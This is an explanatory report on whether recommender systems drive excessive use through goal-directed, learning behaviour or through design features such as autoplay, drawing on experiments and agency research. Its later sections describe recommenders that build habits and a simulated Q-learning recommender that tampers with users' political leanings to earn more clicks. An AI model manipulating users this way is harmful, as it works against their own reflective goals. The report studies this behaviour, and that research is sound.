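# Do recommender systems cause excessive use because they pursue goals, adapt and learn, or because of simpler design features?

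## How recommender systems choose videos, and what counts as excessive use

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a user sees and in what order, usually by predicting how the user will respond to each. Recommenders fill the main feeds of video and social media apps, and many people spend more time in those feeds than they want to. Researchers disagree about why. The philosopher Barnaby Crook argues that recommenders lead to overuse because they resemble agents in that they pursue a goal, adapt to the user's state and learn ways of choosing that no programmer wrote. A rival explanation is that simply matching videos to users' tastes would also lead to overuse if the interface never stopped offering more. Both explanations start from engagement, which is measured use (minutes watched, videos viewed, likes, return visits) and can be high without being excessive.

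### From the catalog to the screen

According to TikTok's public description of its For You feed, a video must pass moderation before it can be recommended. The catalog is so large that a model would be too slow if it examined every video closely for every user. Recommendation therefore starts with candidate selection, a rough step that cuts the catalog down to a manageable set.

X (2026), formerly Twitter, describes this step in the documentation for its feed code. Some candidates are recent posts from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from a similarity search. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, a second does the same for every post, and the system fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's. If our user has lingered on recipes before, the cooking clip is probably among them. Further rounds of filtering can follow. *Heterogeneous Multi-treatment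 Uplift Modeling for Trade-off Optimization in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) describes a short-video service in which each stage passes a smaller set to the next, and the last reordering happens on the user's own device.

Next comes prediction. For each surviving video, TikTok estimates how likely the user is to like it, share it, comment, finish it, skip it or watch for a certain length of time. The model at X predicts fifteen responses, including unwelcome ones such as blocking the author. A formula then merges the predictions into one number. With three responses it looks like this:

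score = (a × expected seconds watched) + (b × chance of a like) + (c × chance of a share)

The weights a, b and c set how much each response counts. A leaked TikTok document that Gizmodo described contains a similar formula, labelled highly simplified, with terms for likes, comments, playing time and whether the user plays the video at all. On X, responses such as blocking or reporting a post have negative weights and lower its ranking.

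Here are three videos with invented numbers, where a = 1, b = 20 and c = 50:

| Video | Expected seconds watched | Chance of a like | Chance of a share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy sketch | 14 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 14 + 6 + 5 = 25.0 |
| Cooking clip | 22 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 22 + 1 + 0.5 = 23.5 |
| Football highlights | 18 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 18 + 0.8 + 1 = 19.8 |

The comedy sketch ranks first. If the weights b and c are set to zero, so that only watching counts, it drops to last place, behind the cooking clip and the football, even though the predictions are the same.

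The predictions come from a model that has learned from data, but people at the company have usually chosen the weight given to each prediction, which matters for any claim about what a recommender is "trying" to do. He, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* that the industry mostly relies on hand-designed formulas to combine the predictions, although they replaced theirs with a learned model at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. Platforms also change the weights often (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*). Different kinds of engagement can move in opposite directions. He, Xu and colleagues repeatedly saw models that did better on both watch time and interactions in recorded data, but raised watch time and reduced interactions among real users.

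TikTok and X adjust the ranking before showing the feed. TikTok replaces top-ranked videos that are too similar to one another, such as those with the same soundtrack, and X lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly.

Then the user reacts, say by watching the cooking clip twice and skipping the football. The app records both reactions and uses them to train the model that will rank tomorrow's videos, or the next few minutes' videos where training runs continuously. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe an example of this loop. A large short-video platform ran a campaign against late-night use, in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. For a randomly chosen group of users, the platform raised the ranking scores of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75%, total use rose by 2.18%,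 and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues favor the explanation that users' reactions revealed an appetite for celebrity content, which the recommender then supplied. Because the recommender's learning was not itself randomized, the evidence for that last step comes from patterns in the platform's logs. Some users may also have acquired a taste for celebrity clips that would have lasted even if the recommender had not adapted.

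Users can also steer a feed away from a topic, but the effect is less lasting. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, found that TikTok's feed responded when accounts signaled disinterest in a topic. Once the signals stopped, the topic came to dominate many of the feeds again.

### Predicting the next response, or maximizing later ones

The systems described so far rely on a model that forecasts what a user will do with a given video now. Engineers train the model on recorded cases, adjusting it to reduce the difference between its forecasts and what users actually did. The system then shows the video with the best score and repeats the process. *RecoMind*, a paper from Pinterest (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), calls models of this type greedy and one-step. They cannot give up some reward now to get more later, but they can still keep someone watching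 for a long time, since a series of good videos is a reason to stay.

Reinforcement learning can. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2021) defines it as goal-directed learning that maximizes the total reward from interaction with an environment. Each user response earns a number, the reward, and the system learns a policy, meaning a rule for picking the next item from the user's history so far. A good policy makes this sum large:

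r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present item, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) explains that when γ approaches 0, only the immediate reward counts, as in the greedy case.

In an invented example, video A would earn a reward of 1.0 but leave the user bored, so the next two videos would earn only 0.2 each. Video B would earn 0.6 but give the user a new interest, so the next two would earn 0.8 each. A one-step system picks A. A system that maximizes the discounted sum with γ = 0.9 picks B, because the sum is about 1.97 for B and 1.34 for A.

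Rewards in real systems can be simple. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, trained a music recommender in which each track earns 1 point for a like plus a tenth of the fraction that the user listened to. They set γ at 0.9, so a reward ten tracks ahead counts for about 35% of its value. They refer to long-term user satisfaction, but the reward measures engagement, and "long-term" means one run of consecutive recommendations. The Pinterest framework likewise stops counting when the user leaves. If every reward is zero or more and the sum ends when the user leaves, then delaying the exit is one way to increase the sum, without anyone having to program that in.

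A working system may not find such a strategy. Learning by trial and error on real users can spoil their experience, so Ben Ayed and colleagues trained their policy in a simulator built from the existing one-step model. They also took the rewards from that model's predictions, partly to keep the new policy close to the old behavior. They described reinforcement learning in very large online recommenders as still scarce in 2025. Matveev and colleagues point out that two deployed systems, OneRec and OxygenREC, use reinforcement learning to align their output with an existing ranking model, not to optimize long-term reward. So when a company reports that its feed uses reinforcement learning, readers still need to know what the reward is and how far into the future it is added up.

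### Design features and the moment of stopping

Some parts of an app affect use whatever the recommender picks. They work mostly on the moment at which a user might put the phone down:

- Autoplay starts the next video by itself. Continuing takes no action, and stopping takes one.
- Endless scrolling removes the bottom of the page, which would otherwise give the user a natural place to quit.
- Short clips bring an ending every few seconds, but with the next clip already on its way. A dull one costs little, and the next may be better.
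- Notifications act after the user has stopped, and prompt a new session.
- Likes and comments give people who post a reason to come back and check.

Anna Desmarais collected researchers' views on several of these in *Is social media addictive by design and can you beat the algorithm?*, a Euronews article updated in May 2026. Christian Montag, who studies cognitive and brain sciences at the University of Macau, told her that he keeps looking forward to the next clip even when the current one is poor, because something new arrives every 15 seconds or so. Natasha Schüll of New York University compared the apps to slot machines, which also deliver rewards unpredictably.

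Montag's list of features that can lead to compulsive use includes the "For You" page alongside the like button and endless scrolling. This grouping is reasonable for describing the product, but this report needs to separate the recommender from the simpler design features. The two also interact, since autoplay is less effective at keeping people watching if the next video is bad, and an excellent recommender has less effect if users must search for every video. Experiments that change one feature and hold the rest fixed could measure how many minutes of use each adds.

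### Heavy, habitual, regretted and addictive use

Heavy use means a large amount of use. If someone watches three hours of woodworking videos a day and would, on reflection, choose to do so again, their use is heavy but not excessive.

Use is habitual when using an app today makes a person want to use it more tomorrow. This too can be harmless, as when people learn their way around an app or make friends on it and so get more out of each visit.

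In this report, excessive use means use beyond what a person would choose on reflection. Evidence of either regretted use or self-control problems is relevant. Regretted use is use that a person looks back on and wishes had been shorter. A person has a self-control problem if they use an app more than they would have chosen in advance, a definition economists prefer because they can test it. The two don't always coincide, since people may regret an evening for reasons they could not have foreseen.

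The meaning of "addictive" is contested. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, June 2026), a policy brief, describes two ways of using the word. Economists define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems, as with nicotine. Psychiatrists use the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, whose current edition includes gambling as the only behavioral addiction in its chapter on addictive disorders. People with gambling disorder continue despite harm and find the behavior hard to control. The manual does not list social media addiction as a disorder, and researchers in different disciplines still disagree about how to define it. A person can therefore be addicted in the economist's sense without having a disorder that a psychiatrist would diagnose.

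Questionnaires for problematic use draw on clinical ideas of addiction. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), for example, uses a 16-question scale adapted from two established instruments, the Mobile Phone Problem Use Scale and the Bergen Facebook Addiction Scale. Respondents report how often in the past three weeks they have, for instance, used their phone longer than intended or lost sleep because of it. Each answer is scored from 0 ("never") to 1 ("always"), and the scores are added up. The questions cover six components that psychologists associate with addiction: salience (the activity dominates a person's attention), tolerance (needing more of it), mood modification, relapse, withdrawal and conflict.

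The share of participants who count as excessive users depends heavily on the threshold. While 84% often or always had at least one of the milder experiences, 41% had at least one of the more severe ones. On average, each severe item applied to only 11%, and just 19% thought that their phone made their life worse. Some items are also ambiguous. More than 70% checked their phone immediately on waking, which may be a symptom of excessive use or may reflect using the phone as an alarm clock. Another item, about using the phone to relax before sleep, would apply equally well to reading a novel. Self-reports also depend on memory and on how people think they ought to feel about their phones. Finally, a scale about phones in general doesn't separate watching recommended videos from texting, so a high score provides very little evidence about recommenders.

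### An experiment on self-control

The same study, still one of the most careful attempts to measure excessive use, did not rely on questionnaires alone. In the spring of 2020, Allcott and colleagues recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads that did not reveal the subject. Participants installed an Android app, Phone Dashboard, which recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen, but not what the app was showing. The final sample was 1,933 people. The study tracked Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, but not TikTok. Participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on the tracked apps.

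To measure habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen quarter of the participants to cut back. For three weeks, these people earned the equivalent of $2.50 for each hour they cut, up to $150. They used the six apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a 39% reduction. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. If each day's use didn't depend on earlier use, it should have gone back up as soon as the payments stopped.

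To test self-control, the researchers gave a separately randomized 60% of participants a tool for setting daily limits on individual apps. New limits took effect the next day, and most people could not lift them immediately. Using the tool was optional and unpaid, but 89% of participants who had it set limits low enough to restrict their use at some point, and 78% still had such limits in the final weeks. Use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, although roughly half of that time moved to other apps on the phone. When asked on what terms they would give up the tool, participants valued three more weeks of it at $4.20 on average. People who liked their current use would have no reason to pay to restrict it.

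The control group also slightly underestimated its future use of the apps, by about 6 minutes a day, even though the surveys had just reminded everyone of their recent use.

To get from these results to a share of total use, Allcott and colleagues built a model with two moving parts. Temptation adds an extra pull at the moment of choice, which the person did not count when planning. Habit is a stock that grows with use and fades with time:

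next period's stock = ρ × (present stock + present use)

The researchers estimated ρ (rho) at about 0.3 for each three-week period. In the fitted model, using the apps for one extra minute a day for three weeks adds about a third of a minute a day over the next three weeks. Removing temptation would directly cut use by about 24 minutes a day, close to the reduction the limits achieved. Lower use would also weaken the habit and reduce use further, bringing the model's estimate of the total reduction to 48 minutes a day, or 31% of all use of the six apps.

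Users vary widely around the average. According to Allcott and colleagues in the 2026 brief, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants, more than 60 minutes for 32%, and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The earlier paper put the lowest group at 26%.

The 31% estimate depends on assumptions about the shape of demand and how habits fade. One prediction was also wrong, since the effect of the limits should have grown as habits weakened but instead shrank a little. Alternative choices mostly gave higher estimates. The main version conservatively assumes that the limits removed temptation completely, and weighting the sample to resemble the US adult population gave a larger effect. However, the surveys walked people through setting their limits, and the researchers expect that the tool alone would have had a smaller effect. The pandemic had also just begun,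 which raised screen time, although participants' answers about 2019 suggested self-control problems of similar size.

The experiment's main limitation for the dispute over recommenders is that it did not vary any algorithm or design feature of the apps. Web browsers, where no single recommender chooses what people see, were the second most used item after Facebook, at 44 minutes a day compared with 23 for YouTube. The 48 minutes are therefore an estimate of the excess use in that sample, and they cannot be divided among recommendations, autoplay and messages from friends. Today's figure could well differ, since short-video feeds have spread across the platforms since 2020.

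In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues conclude that many people are addicted to social media in the economic sense. They do not conclude that it harms its users overall, because people can overuse a product and still get a great deal out of it. Some overuse may not be a failure of self-control, since people also stay on a platform to avoid missing out when everyone else is there. The brief classes a feature as addictive if users would choose in advance to be without it, even though they use it in the moment. If people would also want more of the feature later, it is merely engaging. Both kinds of feature can add the same number of minutes, and Allcott and colleagues call for more research on telling them apart.

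## The claim that agent-like properties explain overuse, and how to test it

The phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues measured how much people overuse their apps, but not why. The philosopher Barnaby Crook proposes a cause in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* (2025). He argues that recommenders have some properties of an agent but lack others, and that this combination makes them hard for people to handle. The paper is about AI systems in general, with overuse of digital platforms as its case study.

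### Eight dimensions of agency

Philosophers, biologists, psychologists and engineers mean different things by "agency". Crook collects the properties that each field considers important and merges those that overlap. He ends up with eight, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. As an example, he scores a deep neural network trained with reinforcement learning to maximize watch time on a platform like YouTube.

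| Dimension | Meaning | Crook's score for the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Reliably bringing about particular results across varied contexts | High |
| Structural coherence | Having parts that work together | High |
| Flexibility | Behaving differently in different contexts | Moderate to high |
| Learning | Behaving differently after experience | Fairly high |
| Autonomy | Starting actions without outside prompting | Low to moderate |
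| Temporal coherence | Coordinating earlier and later actions | Low to moderate |
| Reflexivity | Reflecting on one's own goals and reasons | Very low |
| Embodiment | Having a physical body in an environment | Very low |

The recommender scores high on goal-directedness because training adjusts the whole network to optimize a single number. It is flexible because it fits its choices to each user's state, although it can't invent new kinds of action as an animal can. It learns well from sparse data (most users never see most videos), but it needs many more examples than an animal does and can't apply its skills to other tasks. Its autonomy is limited because it acts only when a user opens the app.

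These are rough judgments, and Crook calls his chart purely illustrative. His example is also more agent-like than many real feeds, since reinforcement learning was still rare in very large recommenders in 2025. An ordinary one-step recommender would keep most of its score for goal-directedness but lose some for temporal coherence, which in Crook's scheme includes planning.

### From agency to overuse

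Crook then separates the properties by which people recognize an agent from those that make an agent hard to deal with. A runner who meets a growling dog slows down or takes another route, because the dog has a body, moves by itself and plainly prefers the runner to stay away. A recommender gives no such warning, but like dogs and people, it pursues a goal, adapts and learns. These less visible properties make it good at achieving its goal.

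That is a risk only if its goal conflicts with the user's. Crook calls a system adversarial to a person if it behaves as if it were maximizing a measure that depends on that person acting against their own higher-order goals. These are goals people choose on reflection and revisit from time to time, such as staying healthy or doing well at work. Someone acts against such a goal if a reasonable alternative would have given them a better chance of reaching it. A system can fit this definition without malice or any representation of what the person wants.

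Under this definition, a system can be adversarial to one person but not to another. The contented woodworking viewer from the last section and a student who watches instead of sleeping may each add three hours to a platform's total, but the recommender is adversarial only to the student.

Crook then gives four conditions. If all of them hold, the system's mix of agent-like properties helps to explain a harm:

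1. The person suffers the harm by acting against their higher-order goals while using the system.
2. The system is adversarial to that person.
3. The harm depends on the system's agent-like properties. Without them, it would not have occurred or would have been milder.
4. The harm depends on the person's failure to recognize the system as an agent. With that recognition, it would not have occurred or would have been milder.

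As evidence of harm, Crook cites users who report spending more time on platforms than they would like, and a correlation between excessive use and poor mental health. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues is better evidence, since it shows people accepting restrictions on their own future use. To show that recommenders are adversarial, Crook points out that advertisers pay platforms for attention. Platforms mostly keep their exact performance measures secret, so he claims only that recommenders behave as if they were maximizing something correlated with time spent. The published ranking formulas support this modest claim.

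### Would the harm have been milder?

The dispute in this report is about the third condition. To support it, Crook cites two surveys, by Hasan and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues, that link recommenders and personalization to excessive or addictive use. He then states that goal-directedness, flexibility and learned strategies are "the most plausible explanation for these effects." Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the findings.

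This kind of inference is only as strong as its comparison with other hypotheses, and Crook doesn't make that comparison at this point. Suppose a basic recommender learned a user's favorite topics once and never updated them. If people stay too long with videos they like, surveys would still find that personalization is associated with overuse. The findings therefore fit this rival explanation about as well as they fit Crook's.

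The condition is also easy to satisfy. If the agent-like properties added one minute to an hour of excessive use, the harm would have been milder without them, so the condition would hold. But nobody would call them the main cause, because that depends on how many minutes they add.

Finally, a recommender without these properties would still have to show the user something, and Crook doesn't specify what. Use might fall sharply if it showed random clips, because people would get bored, but might hardly fall if it showed a fixed selection from the user's favorite topics. "Without the agent-like properties" therefore describes several different experiments, which could have very different results.

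Crook's position is more moderate than the phrase "most plausible explanation" suggests. He accepts app design, brain mechanisms, and social and psychological factors as complementary causes, and he does not claim that agent-like properties are enough to explain the harm. Someone who thinks autoplay matters a great deal can therefore agree with him, as long as they also think the recommender's agent-like properties make overuse noticeably worse. Crook also asks for more empirical work.

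Crook calls the fourth condition, that users fail to recognize the system's agency, the most contentious. He cites evidence that people respond differently to a system depending on the words researchers use to describe it, but considers this only suggestive. If the condition holds, clearly telling people that a feed is partly agent-like should make them more careful. If telling them made no difference, the agent-like properties could still be causing overuse, but users' failure to recognize them would not be part of the reason.

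### Software whose reward depends on the user

Others had described recommenders as agents before Crook. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, define an intelligent software agent as a program that has a model of its environment, uses the model to pursue its goals, and updates it from the results. A recommender's environment includes the user, and its reward depends on what the user does, for example on a click. In an idealized version, the program chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility in the present state *s*:

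EU(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) × U(a, s′)

P is the probability that the action leads to a new state s′, U is the value of that outcome to the program, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The designer fixes U, while the program can learn P from experience. Real systems usually use learned shortcuts that lead to similar choices instead of computing the whole sum.

The program's utility is separate from the user's, so the two may rise together or conflict. Burr and colleagues call it trading when both gain, as when a user finds a good video and the platform gets its click. In nudging, the program makes use of the user's biases, which may leave the user worse off. The program can also coerce the user with a promotional video that can't be skipped, or deceive the user with a misleading headline. Each of these affects one choice at a time.

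Burr and colleagues describe addiction as a possible side effect of many such choices. A rewarding video brings the user back for more of the same kind, the recommender learns from the user's clicks which videos are rewarding, and use increases. When a search engine answers a question, the user's need is met and the exchange ends, but each round of this loop can increase the appetite for the next. In 2018, they judged the evidence insufficient to settle whether this happens.

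The loop requires a system that learns, which seems to favor Crook's explanation, but one of Burr and colleagues' examples points the other way. In 2012, Cristianini and two co-workers trained a model on the headlines and short descriptions of paired news stories, one with many clicks and one with few. They used it to rank 33 British and American outlets by their appeal to the BBC's audience, and the *Daily Mirror*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Sun* all ranked above the BBC. To explain why these people were nevertheless reading the BBC, Burr and colleagues suggest that users may not go looking for tabloid-style stories but can't resist them when they see them. The model that captured this weakness, if it was one, was a simple scoring function. It gave everyone the same scores and did not plan ahead or adapt to a reader's state.

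### Tests of goal-directedness

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects on the world. A firm, for example, would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. This test is stricter than asking whether something behaves as if it had a goal. A rock that blocks a pipe behaves as if its goal were to stop the water, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

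In less obvious cases, the result depends on what counts as part of the system. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat fails the test. But engineers who knew about the change would have designed a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, where the training process usually counts as an agent but the frozen policy it produces does not.

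A recommender can therefore pass or fail depending on whether it is still training. If football clips used to keep people watching but began to make them close the app, a recommender that had stopped training would keep applying its old rule. One that was still training on new responses would start to show fewer football clips.

Kenton and colleagues also apply the test to a proposed safeguard. Earlier researchers had suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But engineers commonly build such models from records of past users, and those records reflect how recommendations affect people. If people's opinions responded differently to what they saw, the records would differ, and so would the model and the policy trained on it. When the user model is built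 this way, the recommender still influences users in a goal-directed way.

To distinguish agent-like recommenders from simple design features as explanations of overuse, we have to apply the test to the software alone and hold staff decisions fixed. Autoplay fails the test on its own. But a company that experiments on its interface would drop autoplay if it started driving users away, so autoplay and the company together pass, just as the thermostat and its engineers do.

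The test also gives only a yes or a no, and somebody has to label the parts of the causal model by hand first. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, raise both points and offer a measure with degrees. They ask how much better one can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, with whatever level of skill fits best, than by assuming that it acts at random. In their example, a mouse goes left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, its score is

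0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0.

A recommender that chooses between two clips and picks the one the user would watch for longer 80% of the time has the same goal-directedness toward watch time as the mouse in the earlier example, 0.19. The score is the same whether the recommender plans ahead, retrains every minute or just counts which topics the user has finished before. A very basic recommender can be strongly goal-directed in this sense, so a high score does little to support Crook's explanation over the rival one.

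Planning is a better property to examine for a difference. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat goal-directedness and long-term planning as separate characteristics, so a system can have much of one and little of the other. But they warn that even a simple predictor may shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them, depending on how engineers train it.

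### The rival explanation

According to the rival explanation, recommendations matter, but a basic method can find plenty of videos that people like, and design features such as autoplay keep them watching. On this view, planning, rapid adaptation and strategies that nobody programmed add little to overuse.

Some evidence shows overuse where a recommender plays little part. In *Just One More Clip*, Bao (2025) studied a short drama series on an American platform, with episodes about a minute long. No recommender has to choose the next episode, because it is the next part of the story. Bao inferred how much viewers had planned to watch from how much credit they chose to buy, and found that they watched 82% more than planned. Bao proposes that temptation outlasts each episode, so the next one renews it before it has faded. Bao first estimated that temptation lasts 6.6 minutes on average. A newer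 abstract, *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026), posted on the blog Marginal Revolution, gives an estimate of 11.2 minutes. However, the writers of a series do have to make people want to see the next episode, and viewers who pay for a drama may not resemble people scrolling through a free feed.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued for the design explanation in *TikTok's Secret Sauce*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in December 2022. From TikTok's own description, leaked documents and outside studies, he concluded that its algorithm was a standard recommender like those of its competitors. Its predictions did not seem especially accurate, since only about 5% of views led to a like. He thought the swipe made the difference. A YouTube user who picked a bad video had to go back and look for another, while a TikTok user could skip one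 almost without noticing. Swiping also removes the decision to watch, so videos that appeal to people's basest impulses do well even if few people would have clicked on them.

Narayanan was explaining why TikTok became popular, however, not why people overuse it. He also compared its algorithm with those of other large platforms, not with simpler ones. A standard recommender still learns from users and ranks videos for engagement, so Crook could accept that TikTok's is ordinary and still blame it for overuse. The format was not enough for success either, since YouTube Shorts and Instagram Reels had both copied it by 2022 and worked less well. Narayanan attributes this mainly to their creators and histories. Swiping also helps the recommender. Because users can skip a poor suggestion so easily, TikTok can try unfamiliar topics and discover interests it would otherwise have missed.

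### A ladder of comparisons

Researchers could test which explanation is closer to the truth by randomly assigning users to recommenders with different levels of sophistication, while keeping the catalog and interface the same for everyone.

| Recommender | What it adds | What the increase in excessive use would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Random or popular items | Nothing specific to the user | The starting point |
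| Simple personalization | A match to past tastes, which then stays fixed | The effect of taste-matching, which both explanations allow for |
| Continual updating | Adjustment to the user's present behavior, and learning from each response | Flexibility and learning |
| Long-horizon optimization | Choosing items for their effect on later use | Goal-directedness over time, including learned strategies that give up a view now for more use later |

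If nearly all the excessive use appeared with simple personalization, the rival explanation would be correct about the recommender. If most of it appeared only with continual updating or long-horizon optimization, the evidence would favor Crook.

A continually updated recommender both responds to recent viewing and keeps learning, and a careful experiment would separate these two properties. A model whose parameters never change can still respond to the last ten clips someone watched, which is flexibility without further learning. One group could use this model, and another could use the same model with retraining switched on.

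No step in the test isolates goal-directedness. Even a list of popular items has some of it, because the platform picks items that have drawn viewers before. To vary it directly, researchers would keep flexibility and learning the same and change the target, for instance from minutes watched to whether users later say the time was well spent.

A switch-off experiment, which removes personalization altogether, goes from the top of the ladder to the bottom in one step. Here are two invented apps, with use in minutes a day:

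| Recommender | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Popular items | 40 | 40 |
| Simple personalization | 63 | 45 |
| Continual updating | 68 | 56 |
| Long-horizon optimization | 70 | 70 |

Removing personalization cuts use by 30 minutes in both apps. In app A, taste-matching accounts for 23 of those minutes and more agent-like properties account for the other 7. In app B, the split is 5 and 25. The switch-off experiment gives the same result for both apps, so it cannot show how much of the effect comes from simple personalization and how much from flexibility, learning or planning.

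The comparison also needs a measure of excess, because a better recommender may add minutes that users are glad to have spent. Users in each group should therefore be able to set limits on their future use, as in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues. The comparison should run for weeks, since habits take time to form.

Researchers have begun to build tools that isolate one part of a recommender. *WatchLens* (2026) describes a video platform with separate settings for the home feed and for the recommendations on the page where a video plays. In a case study with 1,000 popular short videos, every participant's home feed drew evenly on five categories. On the watch page, one group got more videos from the category they were watching, and the other got an even mix of all five. The two groups normally watched similar amounts of short video. Both policies belong near the bottom of the ladder,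 because neither used any information about a person's tastes beyond the video on the screen.

### When two causes overlap

The ladder keeps the interface fixed, but the effect of a recommender may depend on the interface. In another invented example, an app can have autoplay or not, and its feed can either adapt to the user or show everyone the same popular items. Average use in minutes a day is:

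| | Without autoplay | With autoplay |
|---|---|---|
| Same feed for everyone | 30 | 40 |
| Adaptive feed | 45 | 70 |

Removing autoplay from the full app reduces use from 70 minutes to 45, and removing the adaptive feed instead reduces it to 40. Removing both reduces it to 30, a drop of 40 minutes. The separate reductions of 25 and 30 minutes add up to 55, so they can't be treated as each feature's share of the 40 minutes.

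The shares overlap. Autoplay alone adds 10 minutes and the adaptive feed alone adds 15, which leaves 15 of the 40 that appear only when the app has both:

70 − 45 − 40 + 30 = 15

Those 15 minutes come from the interaction between the two causes. Removing either cause eliminates them, so adding the two reductions counts them twice.

Separate experiments on autoplay and on the feed would miss this, because they would produce the figures 70, 45 and 40, but not the 30 minutes of use with neither. If use with neither were 15 minutes instead, the same three figures would mean that the causes don't interact, because autoplay would always add 25 minutes and the feed would always add 30. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need a two-by-two experiment, which randomly assigns each person to one of the four versions.

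Dividing the shared 15 minutes equally would credit autoplay with 17.5 minutes and the feed with 22.5, but this is an accounting convention and adds no information about the causes. If all the minutes in this example were excessive, Crook's third condition might well hold, since the harm would be milder without the adaptive feed. The harm would also be milder without autoplay, and the two facts are compatible.

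The two-by-two experiment also would not show which property of the adaptive feed was responsible for any effect, because the feed combines taste-matching with every property above it on the ladder. Testing all four recommenders with and without autoplay would take eight groups. That experiment would show whether autoplay adds more minutes of use to a feed that keeps learning than to one that matched the user's tastes once and then stopped learning.

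## Models of what a learning recommender could do to its users

An experiment with eight groups of real users would be expensive, and few researchers outside the platforms can change a large recommender. Many outside researchers build models instead. They set rules for how users behave, add a recommender that is rewarded for engagement, and work out what happens by algebra or simulation.

### A three-day example

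Suppose a recommender picks one item a day for three days. Item A keeps the user watching for 40 minutes and has no effect on later days. Item B holds them for only 30 minutes but starts a habit that adds 10 minutes to every later day.

| Items chosen | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| B, A, A | 30 | 50 | 50 | 130 |
| B, B, A | 30 | 40 | 60 | 130 |
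| B, B, B | 30 | 40 | 50 | 120 |

A system that looks one day ahead picks A each day, because 40 is more than 30, and gets 120 minutes over three days. A system that plans for all three days picks B, A, A and gets 130. If the habit effects add up, B, B, A gives the same total, but even a slight discount on later minutes makes B, A, A the better plan.

Nobody has to tell the planning system about habits. In Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, the program stores an estimate of the total future reward for each choice in each situation. After every step, it moves the estimate for the choice it has just made toward

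reward now + γ × best estimate in the next situation

With γ = 1, the estimates for the first day settle at 120 for A and 130 for B. To reach these estimates, the program only has to try B now and then and record how long the user watches on the following days.

The plan yields more minutes than choosing A every day only if the habit adds more than 5 minutes a day. Planning also matters only because B yields fewer minutes than A on the first day. If B gave 45 minutes and started the same habit, the system that looks one day ahead would pick it every day and get 45, 55 and 65 minutes, building the habit without planning to. We can't tell from these numbers whether the user would regret the extra minutes, because that depends on why the habit formed.

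### Changing users to make them easier to please

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study a recommender that changes its users' opinions to earn more clicks later, which they call user tampering. By their definition, a program is tampering, or exploiting its influence on users, if training it in a world where recommendations cannot change what people like would have led it to make different choices. Picking B on the first day is therefore tampering, because without the habit effect the planner would pick A.

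In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a user receives 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. The recommender uses Q-learning and earns a reward for each click. They built in one way for users to change. Posts from the opposing side make partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

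The program learned a three-stage strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the posts on centrist and left-wing content, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked. For the second half it switched to left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use this strategy on centrists because it had no way to change them.

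This can increase total clicks. Suppose, for illustration, that showing a strong left user eight right-wing posts raises their click rate on left-wing posts from 40% to 75%. The recommender loses 2.4 clicks by showing those eight posts instead of left-wing ones, but the next 15 left-wing posts get 5.25 more clicks than they otherwise would.

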